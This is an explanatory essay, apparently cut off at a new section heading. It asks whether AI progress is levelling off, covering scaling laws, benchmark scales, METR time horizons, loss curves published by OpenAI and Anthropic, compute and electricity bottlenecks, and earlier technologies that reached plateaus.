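# Diminishing returns and bottlenecks to AI progress: can AI keep improving beyond human understanding?

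## What would it mean for AI progress to level off?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become much more capable since about 2020, and researchers, investors and critics disagree about how long this progress can last. By 2026 the best systems were solving problems that had defeated human experts. Noah Smith noted in the newsletter Noahpinion that one model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. People design these systems, evaluate their work and decide how to use it, so improvement might slow once the work becomes too hard for people to follow.

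Most of the argument concerns large language models, programs that generate text and computer code piece by piece. Developers train them in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each piece of a vast body of text from the pieces before it, while an automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. Researchers track the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on, so lower is better. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving an equation or repairing a program, and the procedure adjusts it toward whatever earns a higher score. The finished model can also do more or less computing to produce an answer, usually by varying how much intermediate reasoning it writes out first, which developers call thinking. A model's compute is the amount of calculation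 used to train or run it.

### Ways of levelling off

Returns diminish when each equal addition of an input brings a smaller gain than the one before. A second bag of fertiliser spread on a field adds less to the harvest than the first, and a third adds less again. The harvest still grows with each bag, so diminishing returns may not matter much to a farmer with enough fertiliser.

A bottleneck is a scarce input that limits output even when the other inputs are plentiful. If a bakery has ten bakers and one small oven, hiring another baker won't help it sell more bread, but a second oven might double its sales. A ceiling is the best result that any system could reach on a given task. Noughts and crosses has a low ceiling, because two careful children will draw every game, and replacing either child with a supercomputer would still produce a draw.

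A plateau is a period in which a measure stops rising or nearly stops, as when someone learns to type and then stays at 60 words a minute for a year. The typist may have reached the limit of human fingers or may have stopped practising, and the plateau alone does not show which. The same is true of older technologies, which often followed an S-shaped curve that ended in a plateau.

People who expect AI to level off may be making any of three claims, and they often switch between them. One is that at some point nobody will pay for the next improvement. Scaling laws, the curves that relate a model's compute to its pretraining loss, show that each further improvement in loss costs more than the last.

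Another claim is that developers will run out of ways to tell good answers from bad ones. Reinforcement learning needs a score. For some tasks the score comes from a verifier, a procedure that separates right answers from wrong ones, such as a software test. For others it comes from a grader, which is a person or another model. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Developers find the method harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The same article describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. That result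 is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, since models could be bad at designing evaluations for other reasons.

The remaining claim is that on many tasks AI can't do much better than humans, however much developers spend and however good the feedback is. In Noahpinion, Noah Smith quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where little is left to improve once the ball is nearly a sphere. Smith also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think chess is unusual because machines can play it far better than people. They think election forecasts have a high irreducible error, meaning error that remains because the outcome is partly random or unmeasurable, and that trained human forecasters are already close to that limit. Smith takes the idea seriously but doubts that it would cap AI's effects, because a developer can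 run many copies of a system and each can handle more data than any person.

The remedy depends on which of these is true. Cheaper chips would help with price but wouldn't improve election forecasts. A better way to grade research plans would improve feedback, but that would help only if there are better plans than the ones humans write.

### Producing, checking and understanding

The phrase "beyond human understanding" is also ambiguous. It can mean several things, including that people couldn't have produced an AI's answer or that they can't check it. People can often check an answer they couldn't have produced. For example, almost nobody could find, unaided, the two large prime numbers whose product is a given twenty-digit number, but checking them takes one multiplication.

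They can also check an answer without understanding it. In November 2026 the AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, then used the model to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. A computer can check either version, but a reader doesn't learn from that why the theorem holds. When AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution, according to Noahpinion.

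People can also understand an answer without being able to check it. A city council may understand every sentence of a thirty-year transport plan but have no way to tell whether it is any good until the thirty years have passed. This case is harder for AI training, because reinforcement learning can continue with answers that nobody understands as long as a verifier grades them accurately, but it gets much less training signal when people understand an answer and can't tell whether it is right.

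### The choice of scale

To say that returns are diminishing, one has to compare the sizes of two gains, which requires a scale with equal steps. On a thermometer, for example, a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming wherever it starts. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that AI capability has "no good y-axis", meaning no scale on which each additional unit always represents the same improvement.

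Test scores are a poor measure of whether AI progress is leveling off, because equal gains in score can require very different gains in ability. Going from 40% to 50% on a mathematics test may take only a little more study, while going from 90% to 100% may take much greater mathematical ability, or the reverse, depending on the questions. Scores also have to slow down near 100%, even if ability keeps improving, because they can't go any higher.

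Elo ratings, which chess players use, do better because equal steps in rating multiply the odds of winning by equal amounts. But a person who nearly always outscores another on a mathematics test need not know many times as much mathematics. Indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index combine many benchmarks into one number, and the spacing of their scores comes from the statistical curve their designers assume. Pretraining loss has exact units, but Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which correlates with intelligence, though halving it does not make anyone twice as clever.

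The choice of unit also affects how progress looks on METR's time horizon, though its unit, time, seems more natural. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. Lewis found that a model's horizon roughly doubles for every six extra percentage points on METR's set of tasks, so the same results make a fairly straight line when plotted as scores and a steep upward curve when plotted as hours.

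Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes, though the second figure is very uncertain (Understanding AI gives METR's confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours). If minutes measured capability directly, that one upgrade would, oddly, have added more than all earlier AI progress. Lewis suspects that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder, in which case a steep rise in hours could reflect steady, modest gains in ability.

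In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a similar post on the same forum, Lizka (2026) warns that slopes and turning points in benchmark scores have no real meaning unless the scores have natural units. This seems right, but scores can still show that one model is better than another. Questions about returns also make sense once we name the unit, such as software bugs fixed per dollar. Lewis regards economic measures as the least bad option for roughly this reason.

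### A small gain per step, a large gain per task

Suppose a job consists of *n* steps that must all go right, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It completes the job with probability *pⁿ*. Setting this to one half gives *n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), the number of steps in a job that the model finishes half the time.

| Reliability per step | Gain over the row above | Chain finished half the time |
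|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 9 points | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | about 6,931 steps |

The gains in the middle column shrink tenfold with each row, which looks like diminishing returns, but the chains in the right-hand column grow tenfold. This is because the length of the chain depends almost entirely on the error rate when accuracy is near 100%, and cutting errors to a tenth makes the chain ten times as long.

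Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this algebra in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests made of short questions can give the false impression that progress is slowing. But the algebra doesn't include the compute needed to reduce errors. If each tenfold cut in errors took a hundred times the compute, returns on compute would be diminishing in both columns.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning or prior knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, which fits the point about compounding. Even the best model in this part of the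 study, Qwen3-32B, had lost the correct total in more than half its runs within 15 turns. With a steady 99% accuracy per step, it would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69.

Reliability fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own mistakes led to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues showed this by planting wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected.

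In a separate test, the team measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Models that answered without written reasoning failed beyond about six. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent, these results would imply roughly 99.95% and 99.99% reliability per step, a difference too small for most benchmarks to detect. Sinha and colleagues concede that doing well on such a task is necessary but far from sufficient for long real-world work.

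Later systems have completed much longer chains of steps, sometimes without a better model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The system split the puzzle into single moves, gave each move to a separate agent and settled the answer by voting. It completed more than a million steps without a mistake.

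In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a small open model compute a cryptographic function through 196 dependent steps, carrying exact numbers from each step to the next. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a run would succeed about 14% of the time. On the better of two hosting services, 21 of the 34 runs that reached an answer were correct. Another 71 runs never reached an answer, but some of these were abandoned development runs. Success collapsed when the researchers removed the model's earlier reasoning from its working record.

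Newer models have also improved at the kind of task that earlier models failed when they had to answer without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with marked gains on problems that need many steps in sequence. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra, with reasoning and tools, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Its performance still drops as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test of building working 3D scenes, its score on one set of tasks fell to about a fifth of its short-task level by 13 steps, although it held up much better when it ran inside OpenAI's coding tool.

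Real jobs may not be chains of equally risky steps. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles, found that errors cluster on a few hard steps. Similarly, METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always solved about a third, always failed another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* contains similar evidence. In October 2026, the company estimated that its agents succeeded on 46% of its research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight hours. If the risk of error were constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length would square the chance of success, so 46% would fall to about 21%. The actual drop was much smaller, which suggests that an agent's success depends heavily on whether it can do a particular task at all. If the agent always gets one step wrong, making the easy steps more reliable would not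 help it complete the task.

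## Is each further gain in AI ability costing more?

Researchers use scaling laws to estimate how fast the cost of each gain rises when developers keep the same training method and simply use more compute. For pretraining loss, the usual form is:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the compute used in training. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what comes after "My favourite colour is". The rest, A × C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how quickly extra compute shrinks it.

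If α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Removing another 11% of what remains takes another tenfold increase in compute. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

That exponent comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which fitted such curves to OpenAI's early language models. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range of scale. A developer could therefore train a few small models, fit a curve to their results and estimate how well a far more expensive model would predict text before paying to train it.

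Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind revised the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their own model, Chinchilla, used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but performed better. It was a quarter the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. Their formula also included E, which the 2020 fit had left out, and their published figures imply an exponent of about 0.15 for the reducible part.

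| Increase in compute | Loss left if α = 0.05 | Loss left if α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 71% |
| 100 times | 79% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 35% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 13% |

The two fits differ less than the table suggests. The 2020 exponent describes the whole loss, including the part that no amount of compute can remove, so it was bound to be smaller.

Returns diminish in both columns. But the formula applies to a fixed method, and developers keep changing their methods. Chinchilla reached a lower loss with the same compute, and cheaper chips reduce the price of each unit of C. The law also covers only the prediction of text, so developers can't use it to work out what a given improvement in loss will be worth.

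### The "wall" of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, training larger models seemed to have stopped producing much improvement. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* listed several signs of this. Anthropic had promised a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, by the end of the year, then removed the date from its website. Google had not released a new model of its largest size for a year. Bloomberg and The Information reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all disappointed with recent large training runs. OpenAI's model, code-named Orion, outperformed its predecessors, but by much less than GPT-4 had outperformed GPT-3.

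The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed this. It said Claude 3.5 Opus had improved about as much as expected for its size, and that Anthropic kept it in-house to generate training data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's prices make this plausible. It charged $75 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or piece of a word) for its older large model, Claude 3 Opus, and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outperformed it on several benchmarks. A company that can transfer most of a large model's ability to one that costs a fifth as much has little reason to sell the large one.

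Developers were also finding a better use for their compute. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and warned that new AI laws relied on the assumption that scale was the route to more capable systems. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 that February. Two months later, its reasoning model o3 outperformed GPT-4.5 on most hard problems without being built on a better pretrained model.

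So the episode is poor evidence that the scaling law had failed. OpenAI later published figures confirming that GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the models before it. But at the time, the same money brought more improvement when spent on reinforcement learning.

### Loss curves from inside the labs

Outsiders could only guess at the answer until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They give the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, of 13 base models (models as they stand after pretraining) on the same withheld code from OpenAI's codebase. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

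Running this backwards turns a loss into a typical probability for the right token (strictly, a geometric mean).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model: solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Not yet reached: further new abilities |

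In these terms, seven percentage points separate GPT-4 from a model that solved problems professional mathematicians had thought about for years. Similarly, in a long chain of steps, a small gain per step becomes a large gain per task. But Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and the last row is an extrapolation.

The timing of the fall in loss surprised people more than the levels it reached. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate. METR has since put the speed-up at four to ten times, depending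 on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

There are several reasons to be careful with this bend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even though the model is no worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the curve could hide some progress around 2024 and look too flat in the early years, but this wouldn't explain a steep fall two years later.

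OpenAI also admits that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is but doesn't rule it out. The test also consists entirely of code, so a developer that raised the share of code in its training text would probably do better on it without improving as much at anything else. Raschka mentions that share as one of the things developers adjust. Microsoft's AI chief objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

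Still, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This is METR's reading, as reported by Techkoll, of the loss curve Anthropic published on December 4. The speedup may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

None of this shows whether gains are getting more expensive, because the charts plot loss against the date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead. A company that spends ten times as much can make loss fall faster over time even while each dollar achieves less. OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation, but doesn't separate the contributions of research and compute.

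Pachocki also points out that nobody knows E for this test. As models approach it, loss will fall more slowly, and he expects each small drop in loss to bring a larger leap in intelligence. He may be right, in which case a flattening loss curve would not by itself show that ability had levelled off, and people on both sides would need another measure.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's curve and gave his reasons for not relying on it. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on limits to loss until they understand their models better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied that loss depends only on pretraining and so misses what reinforcement learning adds.

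His figures, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reproduces, set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

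How much those points mean depends on how the index works. Any one benchmark covers only a short stretch of AI history, since early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI puts the useful life of a typical benchmark at one to three years. The ECI joins many of them together with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. In a standard version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

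σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a = 1 and the model is two units better than that, its chance is 88%.

A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. The models don't all have to take the same tests. If one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links them. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page on the method, Anthropic's version adds the company's internal benchmarks, so its scores differ slightly from the public ones.

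On the public index, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Epoch AI compares this with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the data by date instead and found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether this was a quirk of the index. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to the earlier results on each of four measures of ability. They then scored each curve on how well it predicted the later results. Three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests) showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and the best fit was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The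 reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, fitted a single straight line. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on that test, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. It also includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up rely heavily on coding and mathematics, so progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

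Loss and the ECI therefore show fast progress at different times. By Mowshowitz's reading of the data, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, even though the ECI accelerated during those years. Loss then fell steeply in 2026, but METR finds no matching change in the trend of the ECI or of its own capability index.

In a December 5 research note, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use extra output. A model that gains more from each additional page of reasoning can improve on benchmarks even if its loss doesn't fall. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better use of reasoning in different proportions over time. If they are right, the ECI rose steadily because one source of improvement took over as the other slowed, and that steady rise is weak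 evidence that either source will last.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to try to separate progress due to better pretraining from other progress. Among reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as among the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So roughly half the progress would have happened without better pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

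### What could run short

The largest constraint on compute may be how long it takes to build. Using spending figures up to mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result.

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
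| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

These delays also make money scarcer. Nobody knows how much a system a thousand times larger would earn, so investors prefer to pay for a tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next. The longer each step takes to build, the longer they wait to find out. OpenAI's compute was worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. After accounting for the delays, Epoch AI moved that date to about 2035.

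The compute used for training can grow faster than total compute only for a while. Epoch AI expected developers to keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. If training takes a fifth of a company's compute and grows fivefold a year while its total compute grows 2.2-fold, training will use all of it in about two years. On these figures, growth in training compute would have to start slowing around 2026 or 2027.

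Supplying electricity adds to the wait. Colossus, which Epoch AI believed was the largest AI supercomputer of 2025, draws around 300 megawatts. A system ten times its size would need more than a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, and the largest American power stations have taken two to six years to build. The company Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts at its site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, but Epoch AI expected Meta's 1.5-gigawatt Hyperion centre to be finished in late 2029 or 2030.

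Epoch AI may be too pessimistic about this. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, compared with the usual one to two years, and a government in a hurry could shorten other projects. Epoch AI itself thinks it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months. Developers also may not need such large runs. Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, many of them far fewer. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, at about 2 × 10^25. If those estimates are right, most of the 2026 models used less than five times GPT-4's training compute, yet they were far more capable. Kaplan's figure leaves out the cost of the research that made this possible, though, and "most" may exclude the largest models.

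A shortage of text seems less pressing than people feared. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest training a model on about 20 tokens for each of its adjustable numbers. A model that used all 300 trillion tokens in that proportion would need nearly 3 × 10^28 calculations, almost 300 times Kaplan's threshold. Many developers train small models on far more text per adjustable number than that proportion, because small models are cheaper to run, and this would make text run out sooner. Good text on specialised subjects would also run out before the rest.

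Early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute because developers started from almost none. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%, but if it takes half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's account of Grok 4, a model it released in July 2025, suggests that reinforcement learning already took about half of the model's training compute. From that point, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as compute in general.

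Reinforcement learning may also need more compute than other methods for the same gain. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 that the model needed about 100 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of thinking 10 times longer. His estimate is based on one model and a few charts, and later training methods may do better. If it holds generally, reinforcement learning gave developers a large gain around 2024 and 2025 that they can't repeat with the same amount of compute.

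Longer thinking has a different drawback, because the user pays for it again with every question. Ord argues that the cost of AI agents has been rising steeply and that some now cost nearly as much per hour of work as a person. Redwood Research disagrees in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*. A reader commenting on that post suggests checking whether the cost of running a model on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon. A person also charges twice as much for a job that takes twice as long, so a rising cost doesn't matter much if the tasks are getting longer at the same pace. If the cost grew faster than that, a human would become the cheaper option for tasks above some length.

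The answer also depends on whether the question is about the best model or a fixed level of ability. The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, beat Claude 3 Opus at a fifth of the price. A new ability can therefore become commonplace within a year or two, even if it is too expensive for most uses when it first appears.

### Limits and acceleration together

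Stanford University's AI100 report, part of a long-running study of AI, says that scaling is reaching its limits. This is compatible with the ECI rising twice as fast as before, because exponential growth in spending sustained the pace of progress. The ECI gained about 14 points a year in a period when, on Epoch AI's figures, training compute grew about fivefold a year. If compute had been the only cause, each 14-point gain would have required about five times as much compute as the last.

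On the same assumption, if training compute slowed to the 2.2-fold growth of the total, the index would gain only about 7 points a year. This estimate is surely too pessimistic, since better methods contributed a good deal, as the modest compute of the 2026 Claude models shows. But it indicates how much a slowdown in construction could matter. The estimate also depends on equal steps on the ECI being equal gains in ability, which is doubtful.

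METR has looked for such a slowdown inside Anthropic, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises the investigation (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and it saw no strong diminishing returns. Readers can't fully check this last finding because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, another of the 2020 scaling-law researchers, defended the cuts by saying that the details would help others go faster.

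METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gives a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but neither company has doubled its pace twice. Anthropic may have got its boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. If so, the doubling was a one-time shift to a faster steady pace and gives no reason to expect another.

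Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, doubts that scaling caused the recent gains at all. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that much of the recent advance probably comes from conventional software around the model, such as code interpreters and programs that check its work. OpenAI's loss figures are evidence against the view that all of it does, because they measure base models without such tools, and those models improved quickly in 2026. The figures don't measure how much of the gain in finished products came from the models, so Marcus could be right about a large part of it.

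In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam objects to the benchmarks themselves and compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI's staff use its models. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that the models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the best-known forecasts implied. The data cover only five months at one company, but those tasks are closer to what customers pay for than most benchmark questions are. If the models keep improving more slowly on them, each useful gain is costing more than one would infer from the ECI.

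## Why did other technologies level off, and could anyone tell in advance?

Progress doesn't necessarily stop soon after each gain starts to cost more than the last. Older technologies levelled off for different reasons, and some started improving again after being stuck for decades.

### Physical limits

A heat engine, such as a steam engine or a gas turbine, turns heat into motion. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that no such engine can turn all its heat into useful work. In modern terms, the largest share it can convert is 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), where T(cold) is the temperature of the surroundings and T(hot) is the temperature of the heat source, both measured from absolute zero.

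Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 converted less than 1% of the energy in its coal into useful work. The best gas-fired power stations now convert about 64% of their fuel's energy into electricity. Their gas burns at around 1,600°C (1,873 K) and the outside air is at about 300 K, so Carnot's limit, the maximum efficiency of any heat engine working between those temperatures, is 84%. Efficiency has risen more than sixtyfold in three centuries, but at that temperature engineers could get at most about 30% more work from the same fuel. A hotter flame would raise the limit, but it would require turbine blades that could withstand the heat.

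Solar cells have a similar limit. Light arrives in packets called photons, and a cell made of one material wastes photons with too little energy to free an electron, as well as the surplus energy of photons with more than enough. William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated the resulting limit on efficiency in 1961. By modern calculations, a single-material cell can turn at most about 33% of the energy in ordinary sunlight into electricity. Silicon cells, whose practical limit is about 29%, reached 25% in 1999 and almost 28% in 2025.

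But the limit applies only to that design. Cells that stack two materials, each tuned to a different part of the spectrum, have passed 34% in the laboratory. Most buyers also care more about price than efficiency. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the price of solar modules at $256 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a 2,330-fold fall after inflation. The price kept falling by about 10% a year while silicon's efficiency barely moved.

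In both of these cases, physicists could work out the ceiling long before engineers came near it. Most technologies have no such theory.

### Possible but not worth the cost

The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at a little over 900 km/h, about as fast as a new airliner does today. Faster airliners were physically possible, since Concorde flew at more than twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 Concordes ever flew for airlines. Each carried only about 100 passengers and burned several times as much fuel per seat as a jumbo jet. The sonic boom also disturbed people on the ground, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973.

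The speed record for jet aircraft has a similar history. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, propellers, jets and later engines each improved until they neared their limits, and then a better kind of engine replaced them. The last kind reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop a successor. NASA's X-15 rocket plane had already flown at twice that speed in 1967.

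This kind of plateau is hard to predict from the technology alone. In the 1960s, airlines took options on more than 70 Concordes. The aircraft worked, as its engineers had predicted, but the airlines had overestimated how many people would pay to fly on it.

### Progress by another route

Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip takes each second, is a more encouraging case. Intel's 386 chip ran at 16 megahertz in 1985, and the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3,800 in 2004, nearly 240 times as fast. Over the next twenty years, the fastest desktop chips reached about 6,200, and only in short bursts.

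In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained why smaller transistors could run faster without overheating. The power that a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If engineers shrink the transistor and its voltage by a factor k, then C and V both fall by k while f can rise by k. Each transistor uses 1/k² as much power, k² times as many fit in the same area, and the chip gets no hotter.

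Around 2005 this stopped working. At very low voltages, transistors leak current even when switched off, so engineers could no longer lower V in proportion to transistor size. If V stays fixed, the same shrink leaves the power per transistor unchanged, and each square millimetre gives off k² times as much heat. Intel cancelled a planned 4,000-megahertz Pentium 4 in 2004.

But transistors kept shrinking, though this took more and more researchers, and chipmakers used the extra transistors to do more things at once. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that many developers have used to train AI models, runs at less than 2,000 megahertz but has nearly 17,000 small processing units. This did little for programs whose steps have to run one after another, but it helped neural networks enormously, because training them consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which splits easily into parts.

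### Drug discovery and the cost of testing

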